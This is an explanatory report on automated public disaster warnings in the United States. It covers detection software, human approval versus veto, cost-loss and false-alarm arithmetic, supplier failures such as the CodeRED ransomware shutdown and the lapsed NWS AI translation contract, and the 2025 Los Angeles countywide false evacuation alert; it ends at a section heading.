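# Automated disaster warning and emergency escalation: supplier failure, weak testing and human control

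## How a warning travels from detection to the public, and where software decides

Public warning means telling people about a danger early enough for them to act. In the United States, counties, cities and states do most of this work, and their officials can tell a neighbourhood to leave. They depend on software before and after making that decision. Programs scan camera images for smoke, estimate where a fire will spread, show the map on which an official marks the danger area, and send the finished message to phones. Some of these programs are artificial intelligence (AI), meaning models that have learned from examples to recognise smoke or write a paragraph. Others are ordinary software that follows rules written by a programmer. Public bodies buy much of both kinds from private companies.

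The warning chain is the series of steps from detecting a hazard, through deciding to warn and sending the alert, to people acting on it. An escalation is any step that raises the level of response, such as alerting the public, ordering an evacuation or sending armed police. The chain can fail by producing a false alarm or a missed alert. A false alarm is an alert for something that did not happen, or one that reaches people who were never at risk. A missed alert occurs when officials send no alert about a real danger, or send one that is too late or too weak. Measures that reduce one kind of failure tend to increase the other.

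### One wildfire warning, step by step

Imagine a fire that starts on a dry ridge above a California town, out of sight of the nearest houses.

Detection may begin with a camera on a tower, which feeds pictures to a model trained to pick out smoke. California's ALERTCalifornia network has about 1,240 such cameras, according to Pineda and Peterson (2026) in *Oregon and other states across the wildfire-prone Western US are using AI*. They also describe a similar system in Arizona, which flagged possible smoke in the Coconino National Forest in March. Human analysts checked that it was not cloud or dust, then alerted the state's forest service and its largest electric utility, and firefighters contained the blaze before it grew past seven acres. In California, the alert may arrive as a text message. The Los Angeles Times' *As California fires worsen, can AI come to the rescue?* (2023) describes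 a fire battalion chief woken just before 3 a.m. in August 2023 by a text saying that an "anomaly has been confirmed".

A meteorologist at the Arizona utility told Pineda and Peterson that the cameras detect fires about 45 minutes before the first 911 call on average. An official of CAL FIRE, California's state fire agency, said in remarks published by SecurityInfoWatch that the state's system flagged 3,600 fires in 2025, over half of them before any 911 report. Both figures come from satisfied users, and the cameras are mostly in remote areas. Where many people live, someone usually phones in a fire quickly (and some 911 centres now use AI on the calls themselves). The cameras also help little once hurricane-force winds are driving the flames. Pano AI, which supplies the Arizona utility, charges around $50,000 a year for each camera, including risk analysis and a round-the-clock monitoring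 centre.

Somebody must then assess where the fire will go and who is in its way. Ordinary software has long calculated fire spread from wind, slope and fuel. AI now helps to sort satellite data, and FireRescue1's *CAL FIRE turns to AI mapping to sharpen wildfire planning* (2026) describes AI-made maps of buildings, the cleared space around them and evacuation routes across 31 million acres. More ambitious tools are still in research. *How AI is playing a growing role in wildfire response* (Falconer, 2026) describes a University of Washington team's method that predicts how several fires would grow under different levels of firefighting, then recommends where to send crews. Jason Fallon, who heads fire intelligence at the US Wildland Fire Service, told Falconer that nobody yet knows how much such work will help. As an example of what a model can miss, he said that the residents at the end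 of a road may have no cars. Data are also scarce on rare, extreme fires, which are the ones most likely to call for an evacuation.

People still decide whether to issue a warning. Even when a detector correctly identifies smoke, they must choose whether to send a crew, keep watching or evacuate the town, and federal policy does not require local officials to send an alert. In two wildfire disasters, officials deciding without AI delayed an alert or chose not to send phone alerts. In 2016, ProPublica reports, state and local officials near Gatlinburg, Tennessee, lost 15 minutes debating an evacuation order as wildfires approached. By the time the alert went out, power and mobile service had failed and many people in the fire's path could not receive it. More than a dozen people died. In Sonoma County, California, in 2017, officials sent no federal phone alerts because they feared that people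 outside the evacuation area would receive them and clog the roads. Two dozen people died.

Once the official decides to warn our imagined town, they have to write the message, often starting from an empty text box, give it the right event code and obtain whatever permission local policy requires. Since 2021 a team at the University at Albany has built a tool for the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) that prompts the writer step by step to include what social scientists have found makes people act sooner. Language models can also draft alerts. Most emergency agencies forbid staff to use them, but Bittle (2026), in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?*, found that most experts in the field are convinced the practice is already widespread. The DHS's *Fiscal Year 2026 Next Generation Warning System Grant Program* (2026) offers $48 million in federal money for projects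 that may include automated message origination, automatic translation and "Artificial Intelligence (AI)-based enhancements".

The official chooses where to send a warning by drawing a shape on a map or picking zones that the county has named in advance. The City of San Marcos' *Download Genasys emergency app for emergency information* (2026) asks residents to subscribe to such zones in a supplier's app. Ordinary software turns the official's choice into coordinates. A 2018 federal rule requires mobile carriers to cover the whole target area and overshoot it by no more than a tenth of a mile, but signals sometimes reach further. Jeff Howell, then emergency manager of mountainous Yancey County, North Carolina, once sent an alert that reached a neighbouring county and a city in Tennessee, and took an angry call about it. Partly because of that experience, Howell sent no alert when Hurricane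 Helene approached in 2024. Eleven people died in the county.

Sending the alert takes one press of a button. Ordinary software then carries the message, and none of its checks test whether the town is in danger. People read the alert and decide for themselves whether to leave. The last step, cancellation, is easy to forget in planning. If the wind turns or the alert was a mistake, somebody has to write and send another message. In 2018 Hawaii's emergency agency warned the public of an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, and it took 38 minutes to send a correction.

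### The federal gateway and the software in front of it

The button connects to the Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS), a gateway that FEMA runs. President George W. Bush ordered its creation in 2006, after problems with warnings before Hurricane Katrina, so that one message could travel by many routes at once. The Congressional Research Service's *The Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS)* (2026) describes the process. An alerting authority, a public body permitted to send official warnings, submits a message. IPAWS authenticates the sender and checks that the message follows the Common Alerting Protocol, a standard digital format. It then passes the alert to broadcasters, weather radio, internet services and mobile carriers.

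Warnings reach mobile phones through Wireless Emergency Alerts (WEA), messages of up to 360 characters that cell towers broadcast to every compatible phone in the chosen area. People don't have to sign up, so visitors receive the alerts as well as residents, though users can turn local alerts off. Many counties use a commercial system of calls and texts, either alongside WEA or instead of it, which reaches mainly people who have registered. In Colorado, only about four in ten residents have registered, according to research cited in Inside Climate News' *What Happens When Emergency Alerts Don’t Alert Everyone?*.

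FEMA supplies the gateway but not the software for writing alerts. It tells applicants that access to IPAWS "is free" but that each organisation "must procure its own IPAWS-compatible software". Authorities use this alert origination software to write, target and send warnings, and local governments buy it from companies. An applicant also takes an online course of about two hours, signs an agreement with FEMA and obtains a state official's signature for its alerting permissions. The course does not cover the purchased software, and FEMA refers questions about it to the vendor. The Congressional Research Service describes the software as "FEMA-approved", which suggests more scrutiny than FEMA claimed in 2022. The list of suppliers in FEMA's *Demonstrated IPAWS Capabilities* (2022) includes a notice that the IPAWS office "does not certify or endorse any vendor product".

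The price can reach tens of thousands of dollars, according to ProPublica, depending on the number of users, the population, the length of the contract and the extras. Rural and poorer counties struggle to pay, and in an Argonne National Laboratory survey, 82% of local emergency managers named lack of funding as their main barrier to adopting more technology. Grants can cover the purchase but then run out. A county without access has to ask a state official to send the alert, which takes time during an emergency.

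Training and planning matter as well as money. ProPublica identified at least 15 major disasters since 2016 in which officials in the worst-hit communities sent no IPAWS alerts or sent them too late. Reviews were complete for 11 of these disasters, and nine of them blamed a lack of training or planning. In a more encouraging case, Sonoma County enlarged its emergency office after 2017 from five employees to 20, gave one of them the job of alerting, and wrote message templates in advance. It sent 59 alerts in the 2020 fire season, and nobody there died in that year's two major fires, although those fires did not sweep through dense neighbourhoods as fast as the worst fires of 2017.

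### Advice, approval, veto and full automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions that a machine might take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. It treats the degree of automation as a separate design choice for each function, so a warning chain can be highly automated at one step and manual at the next. This gives engineers a more exact vocabulary than the phrase "in the loop", which does not specify what happens when the human does nothing.

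Four automation settings are enough to describe warning systems, and the fire on the ridge can illustrate them all. When the system only advises, a screen shows the smoke and perhaps a suggested evacuation zone, and the official does the rest. Under human approval, the software prepares the complete alert but sends it only after a person confirms it. Under human veto, the software announces that it will send the alert in, say, five minutes, and does so unless a person stops it. Under full automation, the alert goes out as soon as the detector picks up the smoke, and officials learn of it when the public does.

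In most of the wildfire warning chain today, software either advises people or needs their approval to act. Automation comes later in the chain, where a radio or television station can set its equipment to interrupt programmes for a weather-radio alert without staff action. Both approval and veto leave the decision to one person, but they have different results when that person does not respond. During the flood of July 4, 2025, in Kerr County, Texas, which killed more than 100 people, the National Weather Service sent its first phone alert at 1:14 a.m. The county's top elected official was asleep 100 miles away, the sheriff was asleep at home and the emergency manager was ill in bed. The county sent its own first message around 5 a.m., through an opt-in system. If a local warning needs approval and nobody is awake to give it, the warning is not sent, whereas under a veto it would go out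 unless someone stopped it.

A veto might not have helped in Kerr County. The emergency manager, once awake, chose not to use IPAWS, believing the weather service's alerts were enough, and an official who thought that way might have vetoed a local alert. With a veto, every false alarm that nobody catches also goes out. Approval protects the public only if the person checks properly, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, can make approval a reflex. Which arrangement is better depends on how often the detector is wrong and how much harm each kind of error does.

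### When a warning is worth its cost

Meteorologists have a simple rule for the second of these, the cost-loss rule. Let *C* be the cost of warning, which somebody pays whether or not the danger arrives. Let *L* be the loss that a warning would avert, and *p* the probability of the event. Warning costs *C* for certain. Staying silent costs *L* with probability *p*, or *pL* on average. Warning is therefore the cheaper course whenever *pL* is greater than *C*, which is to say:

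*p* > *C*/*L*

Suppose, using invented figures, that evacuating the town costs $400,000 in lost work, lodging and police time, and that a timely evacuation would avert losses worth $40 million, lives included. The threshold for warning is a 1% chance that the fire reaches the town, which is $400,000 divided by $40 million. If the chance is 5%, the average loss from not warning is $2 million, so the official should warn, even though 19 in 20 such warnings will prove unnecessary. If the chance is 0.5%, the average loss is $200,000, and the official should hold off.

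The simple rule leaves out an official's option to wait for better information. Suppose a half-hour delay would show for certain whether the fire is coming, but leave time to avert only half the loss. Waiting would then cost nothing if the fire turns away and $20.4 million if it does not, which is $20 million in losses that can no longer be prevented plus $400,000 for the evacuation. At a 5% chance of fire, waiting costs an average of $1.02 million, against $400,000 for warning at once. Waiting is better only when the chance is below about 2%. In Gatlinburg, many people did not receive the alert because of the 15-minute delay.

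*C* is harder to estimate. Part of it is the effect on later warnings. Inside Climate News notes that people who evacuate and come to feel that they didn't need to are less likely to plan to leave the next time. Another part falls on the official personally. Steven Kuhr, a former emergency management director for New York State, told ProPublica that colleagues had lost their jobs after sounding alarms for disasters that fizzled. An official who counts that risk uses a larger *C* than the public's, and so will warn less often than the public would want, even if the official's arithmetic is correct.

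### Why most alarms from a good detector are false

The rule needs a value for *p*, and a detector's advertised accuracy does not supply it. Take a detector that catches 99% of real events and misfires in only 1% of quiet periods, and suppose that one monitored period in 1,000 contains a real event. In 100,000 periods there are 100 events, of which the detector catches 99. There are also 99,900 quiet periods, and 1% of them, 999, produce a false alarm. Of 1,098 alarms in all, 99 are real:

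99 / (99 + 999) ≈ 9%

Quiet periods so far outnumber events that even a detector with a low error rate can raise more false alarms than true ones. The number of false alarms also grows with the volume of data. Microsoft, a partner in the California camera project, says the system processes more than 7 million images a day. A model that wrongly flagged one image in 100,000 would raise more than 70 false alarms daily.

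If an analyst or another sensor independently checks each alarm with the same accuracy, and the system sends a warning only when both agree, far fewer warnings are false. The second check confirms 98 of the 99 real alarms and about 10 of the 999 false ones, so roughly 91% of the confirmed alarms are real. However, the system misses one more event in every hundred. If either detector could trigger the warning alone, the system would miss almost nothing, but fewer than 5% of its alarms would be real.

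This result depends on the two checks being independent, but an analyst who looks at the same picture may mistake the same fog bank for smoke. If half of the false alarms would always pass both checks, only about 16% of the alarms left after the second check are real. If the analyst approves whatever appears on the screen, the share stays at 9%.

Assume that every real event would call for an evacuation. An alarm that is right 9% of the time is well above the town's 1% threshold, so under the cost-loss rule the town should evacuate on the detector's alarm alone. If each monitored period lasts an hour, that means a needless evacuation about every four days, and no town would keep obeying. Per 100 real events, the second check prevents about 989 needless evacuations, which saves about $396 million at the invented prices, but it misses one more real event, which loses about $40 million. The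 check also has to be quick. If it delays each real warning long enough to forfeit a tenth of the benefit, the delay alone costs about $392 million, which wipes out the net saving. A person has time to check a warning about a wildfire that is hours from the nearest house, but not one about an earthquake, when only seconds separate detection from shaking.

These calculations assume that the software's error rates are known and that it will be available, but a county that buys its tools cannot be sure of either. Vendor dependence is a public body's inability to carry out a task if one supplier fails, withdraws or loses its contract. Red teaming is testing in which people deliberately try to make a system fail before anyone relies on it. Any documented failure of a warning or emergency system therefore raises three questions: what happened to the public body's ability to warn when its supplier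 failed, what the testing had missed, and who could have stopped the escalation in the time available.

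## Two supplier failures in 2025: the CodeRED shutdown and the lapsed weather-translation contract

CodeRED was a commercial service that American cities, counties and sheriffs used to warn residents of floods, fires, gas leaks and bomb threats by phone call, text and email. It reached people who had signed up. Many authorities also used it as their alert origination software, so their messages to IPAWS, the federal gateway, also went through it. An official wrote each message and picked the recipients, and the software, which was not an AI system, delivered it. Los Angeles County had used it temporarily earlier in 2025. That November, criminals broke into it, and Crisis24, the company that supplied it, shut it down permanently.

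### How one intrusion closed two channels

The attackers belonged to INC Ransom, a ransomware group that encrypts victims' files and demands payment to unlock them. They claimed to have entered the system on November 1, 2025. Crisis24's investigation dated the first access to October 31, according to St. Mary's County Government's *CodeRED Emergency Notification System Incident* (2026), a notice from a Maryland customer. On either date, the attackers had access for more than a week before they encrypted the servers on November 10. SecurityWeek's *Ransomware Attack Disrupts Local Emergency Alert System Across US* reports that the group suggested ransom talks had failed because the company would pay only $100,000.

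Customers lost access the same day and learned little about why. Weld County, Colorado, heard on November 11 that the supplier had taken the system offline the day before because of concerns in its IT department. Three days later, the company had still not returned any of the county's calls or emails, according to Weld County's *CodeRED Alert System offline; no impacts to 9-1-1* (2025). Officials in Fort Worth, Texas, wrote on November 13 of "potential security vulnerabilities". This understated the problem, because criminals had encrypted the servers three days before.

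More seriously, the same notice, the City of Fort Worth's *Emergency Management & Communications Alert* (2025), reported that IPAWS was disconnecting the alerting authorities that used CodeRED to write and send their alerts. The city called this a precaution, presumably because authentication at the gateway cannot show who is using the sender's software. An intruder in control of CodeRED might have been able to send a false evacuation order in a county's name to every phone in the county.

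A precaution against false alarms therefore raised the risk of missed alerts. Where a county sent both opt-in calls and wireless alerts through CodeRED, the two failed together, so the county could not fall back on wireless alerts when it lost the calls. Press coverage tended to obscure this by stressing that the Emergency Alert System, the national network that interrupts television and radio, was unaffected. That was true of the network itself, but Kobb (2025) pointed out in *Code Red*, a post to a mailing list about emergency alerting, that authorities used CodeRED to get their messages into it.

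How badly the shutdown affected an authority depended on whether it had another way to reach residents. Beltrami County, Minnesota, had used CodeRED for 12 years. Its emergency manager wrote in a November 24 press release, *CodeRED Decommissioned* (Muller, 2025), that the county could no longer phone its residents. It could still ask the state to send a wireless alert, but this would "slow the process". Its other channels were Facebook, its website, broadcasters and the local press.

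A county that relies on its state also needs the state's connection to IPAWS to work. The South Carolina Emergency Management Division had itself reached IPAWS through CodeRED. In *SCEMD Issues Notice About Emergency Notification System Offline*, it told residents that it and local agencies could still send alerts by other routes, including FEMA's technical support line for IPAWS.

Other places were better prepared. Weld County had a long-standing agreement under which neighbouring Larimer County would send alerts on its behalf. Fort Worth told residents that its backup arrangements left it "fully capable" of sending wireless alerts, but it did not describe those arrangements. KSAT's *CodeRED experiencing cyber incident resulting in service outage* (2025) reported that Kerr County, Texas, also lost CodeRED and told residents it was relying on IPAWS. Four months earlier, during the July flood,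 the county's emergency manager had chosen not to use IPAWS.

None of these authorities mentioned an emergency in which people weren't warned because of the outage. They describe a period of increased risk, when any harm would have depended on whether a fire or flood happened to occur.

### Replacing the service

Crisis24 was already building a successor, CodeRED by Crisis24, in a separate computing environment. After the attack, it brought the launch forward and began moving customers to the new system. It restored their data from a backup dated March 31, 2025, more than seven months before the shutdown. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber-Attack Disrupts OnSolve CodeRED Emergency Notification System* noted that accounts opened after that date were missing.

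Losing accounts is a serious problem for an opt-in service, because residents whose accounts have vanished still expect the county to call. A backup from March would not include anyone who signed up after the Texas floods in July, when people there had the strongest reason to register.

By late November dozens of agencies had gone about two weeks without the service, according to CyberScoop's *Crisis24 shuts down emergency notification system in wake of ransomware attack*. Changing supplier took longer. St. Mary's County commissioners approved another company's product, Regroup Mass Notification, on January 6, 2026, 57 days after the loss of service. On February 9 the county was still promising details of the transition. Douglas County, Colorado, ended its contract "for cause" before it had found a replacement. It could do this because it still had a way to send IPAWS alerts, as the Douglas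 County Sheriff's Office told residents in *Important Nationwide CodeRED Outage Data Breach Update*.

Reports differ on how many places the attack affected because they count different things. CyberScoop's "dozens" refers to agencies. Infosecurity Magazine counted 15 states in which local governments had issued notices, while SecurityWeek named 13 and added "other states". SecurityWeek's 13 do not include Minnesota, Maryland or South Carolina, so at least 16 states were affected. All these counts depend on who had published a notice by the time a reporter looked. Crisis24 closed the old platform to everyone, so the full number is the number of customers who were using it, which none of the three outlets gives.

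The accounts of the stolen passwords changed more. In November customers warned residents that the attackers might have names, addresses, phone numbers and passwords, and advised anyone who had reused a CodeRED password to change it. INC Ransom posted screenshots that appeared to show customers' passwords in readable text. In February 2026 St. Mary's County passed on much milder findings from Crisis24's investigation. One exposed set of data held passwords out of use since 2015, the other held encrypted passwords, and neither contained names or addresses.

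The two accounts of the passwords can both be right, since the readable ones in the screenshots may well have been the old ones. The early advice was still sensible, because somebody who chose a password before 2015 may still be using it elsewhere. The accounts of the theft are harder to reconcile. The investigators found a data-transfer tool but no evidence confirming that data had left the system, whereas Crisis24 had told SecurityWeek in November that data "potentially associated" with CodeRED was already online. Some data probably did get out, because downloadable files are better evidence for a theft than a missing trace on a damaged server is against one.

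### An AI translator without a contract

In April 2025, the National Weather Service (NWS) lost the AI system that translates its English forecasts, watches and warnings into other languages because a contract lapsed, not because of an attack or malfunction. Bilingual forecasters used to translate by hand on top of their normal duties, and a single hurricane advisory could take them an hour. *From Binary to Bilingual* (Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues, 2025) describes how the agency automated the work. It first tried a Google product in 2021 and concluded that it could not build a full system without outside expertise. It then chose Lilt, a translation company, and ran a nine-month trial with its office in San Juan, Puerto Rico, which had translated weather bulletins for decades.

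In the trial, Lilt's model drafted a Spanish version of each bulletin and a forecaster corrected it. After each correction, the model revised the rest of the sentence to fit. A second reviewer approved the finished sentences, and the system stored them. When an identical English sentence appeared in a later bulletin, the system inserted the approved Spanish, so the forecaster only had to correct new sentences. Hurricane bulletins contain a lot of repeated text, and by 2023 the time needed to translate an advisory had fallen from an hour to five to seven minutes.

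Forecasters in San Juan wrote *tronada* for "thunderstorm", a word that Cuban and Mexican colleagues did not recognise, so the national version of the model uses *tormenta eléctrica*.

Urgent warnings take a faster, fully automatic route. The model uses stored sentences where it has them, generates the rest, and finishes in about a minute. *Researchers advance first-of-its-kind AI tool for translating life-saving weather warnings* (Yoksoulian, 2026), a university news article, quotes the project's lead researcher on accuracy scores "above 95%". The published scores of that size measure how closely the model's word predictions matched the forecasters' edits in the San Juan trial. Lilt does not calculate them for the automatic route, which has no edits to compare.

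The NWS therefore built its own check. A second model, with no weather training, translates the output back into English, and scoring software compares the result with the original. The check helps find bulletins that need a closer look, but it can mislead. Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues give the example of the title "Tropical Weather Outlook". The Spanish machine translation was identical to the human one, yet it scored only 0.72 out of 1 on a measure of similarity in meaning. The French version scored 0.94 even though it had turned "outlook" into "forecast", and an office with no French speaker would have had no reason to doubt it. The researchers chose the phrase to show how the measures behave, and such short texts are hard to score, so the example doesn't show how well the system works overall.

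The contract ran out at the end of March 2025, and the translations stopped. The trade publication MeriTalk reports that the renewal was late because a new policy required a department-level review of every contract over $100,000 at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the NWS's parent agency. According to a NOAA employee quoted in Borunda (2025), another contract nearly lapsed that week, and losing it could have disrupted communications during severe storms.

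The agency signed a revised contract about three weeks after the old one expired. On April 24 NOAA announced that translations would be working again by the end of April 28, according to Eos' *Weather alert translations on hold until further notice* (2025), so the gap in service was close to four weeks.

### Who lost the translated warnings

About 26 million people in the United States have a limited command of English, according to *Weather Safety* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Supporters of the project often cite a larger figure, the 68.8 million who speak a language other than English at home, but most of them also speak English well. The number of people who lost translations they had been using must be far smaller than either figure, because about a quarter of local forecast offices took part in the project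 as of December 2025, and readers had to find the translations on a separate experimental website, behind several drop-down menus.

Spanish alerts to phones continued during the lapse. Nextgov's *National Weather Service's AI translation project lacks long-term plan, watchdog says* (2026) explains that the NWS writes them from fixed templates, without AI, because the wireless system cannot carry all the characters Spanish needs. Spanish speakers did lose the fuller text of forecasts and warnings. Speakers of Chinese, Vietnamese, Samoan and French were worse off because the agency sends phone alerts only in English and Spanish, so its website was the main place they could read its warnings. The number of them who missed a warning in April is unknown.

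They could have pasted the English text into a general translation tool, with some risk of error. During Hurricane Beryl in 2024, the National Hurricane Center used the correct Spanish term for "storm surge" in a post, but Facebook's automatic translator rendered it in English as "cyclonic dizziness".

The translation service resumed under a smaller contract, worth $600,000 a year instead of about $1 million. The contract included limited scope to improve the existing models and no work on new languages before April 2026. The NWS requested no project money from Congress for fiscal 2026 because it was waiting for guidance on President Trump's order making English the official language. GAO found that the agency had no long-term plan for the project, and NOAA agreed with its recommendation to write one that sets out goals, resources and risks.

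Reliance on the service has grown. The National Hurricane Center made AI-translated Spanish advisories an official product from the 2025 hurricane season, and the Atlantic season opened on June 1, about five weeks after the translations returned. MeriTalk, drawing on GAO's report, counts 36 local offices and five languages. *Introducing the National Weather Service Artificial Intelligence Language Translation Program*, a later project poster (Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues, 2026), gives 31 offices and "up to 12 languages". The extra languages may have been added since April 2026, when the contract's bar on new languages was due to end, but the difference in offices has no obvious explanation. The National Weather Service's *NWS Product Translations* page still describes the website as experimental.

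### The disaster hotline after the Texas floods

A $100,000 threshold, this time at the Department of Homeland Security, also played a part in the failure of FEMA's disaster helpline three months later. The helpline takes applications for aid after a disaster. It doesn't issue warnings, and human staff, many employed by four private companies, answer the calls. But its daily figures show what happens when a public service depends on a contract and the money stops.

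FEMA renewed the funding for these companies every 30 days. The funding ran out on July 5, 2025, the day after the floods began. Secretary Kristi Noem personally approved any spending request above $100,000, and the new money did not arrive until late on July 10, according to NPR's *Federal records contradict what FEMA leader told Congress about Texas flood response* (2025).

The daily counts below come from documents obtained by The New York Times, as reported in NationofChange's *'Unforgivable'* (2025). The five-day total comes from call logs obtained by NPR. The nine-day figures come from FEMA records that GAO disclosed and Frank (2026) analysed in *FEMA said it answered the phone during the Texas floods*.

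| Period in 2025 | Calls received | Share answered |
|---|---|---|
| July 5 | 3,027 | 99.7% |
| July 6 | 2,363 | 35.8% |
| July 7 | 16,419 | 15.9% |
| July 6 to 10 | about 55,000 | about 27% |
| Nine days in early July | nearly 80,000 | 42% |

Noem called the Times report "fake news". David Richardson, then FEMA's acting head, told a House subcommittee on July 23 that "there was never a lapse in contract" and that most calls had been answered. His first claim is true only in the narrow sense that the umbrella agreements with the companies stayed in force, as Christopher Byrne, a retired federal contracting officer, explained to NPR. But the funding under them expired, and the companies could not work without it. On July 10, Richardson had signed a memo stating that the contract "was placed on hold on July 5" and that the helpline was answering 20% of calls.

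FEMA later defended the second statement by saying that Richardson meant only "intake" calls, from people registering for aid, which it had prioritized. It told Congress that it answered 82.1% of these calls on July 7. Michael Coen, a former FEMA chief of staff, told Frank that this was impossible on a day when 84.1% of all calls went unanswered.

FEMA answered 2,613 calls that day, so the claim could be true only if no more than about 3,180 of the 16,419 callers were registering. That is conceivable, because GAO's *Disaster Assistance High-Risk Series* records only 10,645 applications from the Texas floods by the end of September, and FEMA says about 70% of its applicants apply online. But FEMA declined to tell Frank how many intake calls it had received, so nobody outside the agency can check. Even if the claim is right, roughly 13,800 calls went unanswered that day.

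FEMA gave GAO a different explanation, saying it had cut its extra call-centre capacity by about half after demand fell early in 2025 and then received a sudden influx of calls. This may explain some of the missed calls on July 7. It cannot explain July 6, when the share of calls answered fell by almost two thirds although fewer people called than on the day before. The lapse in funding fits the timing far better than the floods do. The call volume was also not exceptional for the helpline. It received about 85,000 calls a day after Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024 and missed 41% of them, whereas in the nine days of the Texas floods it received under 9,000 a day and missed 58%.

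### Technical, contractual, data and skills dependence

Vendor dependence takes at least four forms, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Technical dependence means that a task stops when the supplier's system stops. CodeRED is a clear example. When it shut down, Beltrami County could still publish messages in several ways, but none of them could wake people with a phone call. The remedy is a second system that does not share the first one's weak point.

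Contractual dependence means that a working system can become unavailable because the buyer loses the right to use it or the money to pay for it. The hotline and translation failures were both almost entirely of this kind. A second supplier does not solve this problem. FEMA lost all four of its call-centre companies on the same evening because one expired funding decision covered them all. The buyer can guard against such lapses by renewing early, exempting emergency services from slow approvals, or writing a right of extension into the contract. Both lapses followed from rules that treated a warning service or a disaster line like any other purchase above a certain price.

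Data dependence arises when the supplier holds records that the task requires. A county that left CodeRED needed its list of residents' phone numbers, and the list it got back was from March. The translation project also depends on data, though less visibly. Forecasters in San Juan produced a collection of about 44,000 sentences, and Lilt's linguists removed more than 9,000 instances of inconsistent or outdated wording from it. The model is good at weather because of the cleaned collection and the glossary. If the NWS has usable copies of both, it could hire another company and start again, though officials told GAO that the initial training of a model takes about three months per language. Otherwise it would also have to rebuild the collection.

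Skills dependence is the hardest to notice, since it does no harm until the supplier is gone. The NWS presents it as an advantage that offices can publish in many languages "without requiring in-house bilingual expertise". This helps an office that never had a Vietnamese speaker, but that office cannot check a Vietnamese warning, or write one when the service stops. Returning to manual translation is difficult even for offices with bilingual staff. *National Weather Service no longer translating products* (O'Malley, 2025) reports that the agency had described manual translation as labour-intensive and unsustainable. According to Smart Cities Dive, officials at two regional offices told GAO that only AI could deliver translations effectively in real time.

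CodeRED's customers probably had some of this problem too. The federal course leaves software training to the vendor, so what staff know about sending an alert is mostly how to use one company's software. Eddie Bertola, a consultant who trains people to send alerts, told Communications Daily (*Debate arises over budget cuts effect on federal emergency alert systems*, 2025) that lack of expertise among state and local authorities was a far bigger challenge than federal budget cuts. Bertola has a financial interest in this view, but reviews of past disasters also suggest that expertise is lacking.

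### The case for shared platforms

These failures are not a reason for counties to run their own warning software. Most could not build it, and those that could would struggle to defend it. Many already struggle to pay for software written by others. Even the NWS, a national scientific agency, decided it could not build a translation system alone. Crisis24 failed to keep criminals out, but it then paid for a forensic investigation and put its replacement through a security audit and outside penetration tests, in which hired specialists try to break in. Customers were moving to the replacement within weeks. A county whose own server had been encrypted would have had to arrange all of that itself. Beltrami County had used CodeRED for 12 years before the attack.

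When a shared warning platform fails, every county on it loses service at once, including neighbours that might have helped. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a county's own system is down one day in 50 and a professionally run shared platform is down one day in 200. A county with no backup would be down a quarter as often on the shared platform. But if two neighbouring counties are willing to send each other's alerts, and they run separate systems that fail independently, both systems would be down only one day in 2,500. If both counties use the shared platform, neither can cover for the other during an outage, and the figure stays at one day in 200.

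The county does best if it buys from one company and its neighbour buys from another of the same quality. Both systems are then down at once on one day in 40,000. That figure depends heavily on the systems failing independently, but two products may rent space from the same cloud provider, and both need FEMA's gateway to reach every phone. Still, the arrangement requires little from a small county beyond an agreement and some practice. Weld County had such an agreement with a neighbour that was ready to send alerts while CodeRED was down.

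## The false evacuation alert in Los Angeles County, January 2025

At 3:56 p.m. on January 9, 2025, Los Angeles County officials sent an evacuation warning meant for people near a new wildfire, the Kenneth Fire, which burned just over 1,000 acres. The warning went to phones across the county, which has about 10 million residents, and to some phones in neighbouring counties. CodeRED's customers had known that their system was down, but the county's alerting software seemed to be working normally. The warning was easy to believe almost anywhere because two far larger fires, the Palisades and Eaton fires, had been burning in the county for two days.

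The county sent the message through Genasys ALERT, conventional software (not AI) made by the company Genasys. A county employee had to approve the message.

### How the target area disappeared

In a letter to Congress, Los Angeles County (2025) described how it handles alert requests during a major emergency. Commanders at the fire decide which areas to evacuate. A county representative at their command post passes the request to an alerting team in the county's emergency operations centre. The team selects the area in Genasys ALERT, writes the text and sends both to IPAWS, the federal gateway.

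On January 9, IPAWS received the alert's text but not its target area. Representative Robert Garcia and thirteen other members of Congress had asked what went wrong, and *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report on Lessons From Kenneth Fire* (2025), from Garcia's office, summarises the answer. The software did not upload the polygon marking the target area to the IPAWS wireless-alert channel, and it did not warn staff that the polygon was missing. Richard Danforth, the head of Genasys, gave shareholders much the same account in March, according to Firehouse's *Technology Wasn't Responsible for Altadena, CA, Wildfire Alert Failures, Company Says* (2025). He said staff had drawn the polygon correctly, but it somehow disappeared afterwards and the system defaulted to the entire county.

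The county told Congress that it knew of no obvious anomaly on the screen while its staff were drafting and sending the message. Staff learned of the error when the public did. Human approval did not prevent the error, because the employee approved a warning for one small area and the software sent a different one. In Hawaii's false missile alert of 2018, by contrast, an officer mistook a drill for a real attack and sent the wrong message.

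### A default that widened the alert

When Genasys ALERT found that the alert had no target area, it filled in the whole county. It could instead have refused to send the alert or asked the user what to do. The reason is probably that the standard alert format lets a sender describe an area by a shape, a county code, or both. A message that has lost its shape can still be valid if it carries the county code, so the gateway, which checks the sender and the format, would have had no grounds to reject it.

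The wide default did get the warning to people near the Kenneth Fire, who would not have received it if the software had silently dropped the message. Under the cost-loss rule, alerting too many people can easily be better than alerting nobody. But the software could also have stopped, shown the employee at the console that the area was missing, and let the employee restore it, probably within a few minutes. If the connection was too poor for that, the county could have asked the state to send the alert.

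When warning software halts an alert, the halt is safe only if the user can see it. Monterey County, California, learned this when a fault blocked staff from sending any alert during a test of its own copy of the Genasys software. In a real fire, an employee who did not notice such a block would believe that residents had received a warning.

More specific wording might have limited the damage. The message announced an evacuation warning for "your area", which was false for nearly everyone who read it. The congressional report, as quoted by the Long Beach Post (2025), suggested naming Calabasas and Agoura Hills instead. A reader 40 miles away could then have seen that the alert was not for them. The message linked to a website with a map, but readers had to scroll down, switch on an interactive map and zoom in to find their neighbourhood, and some had no data connection. The county has since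 added the date and time to its message templates.

### Cancellation, correction and the new prompt

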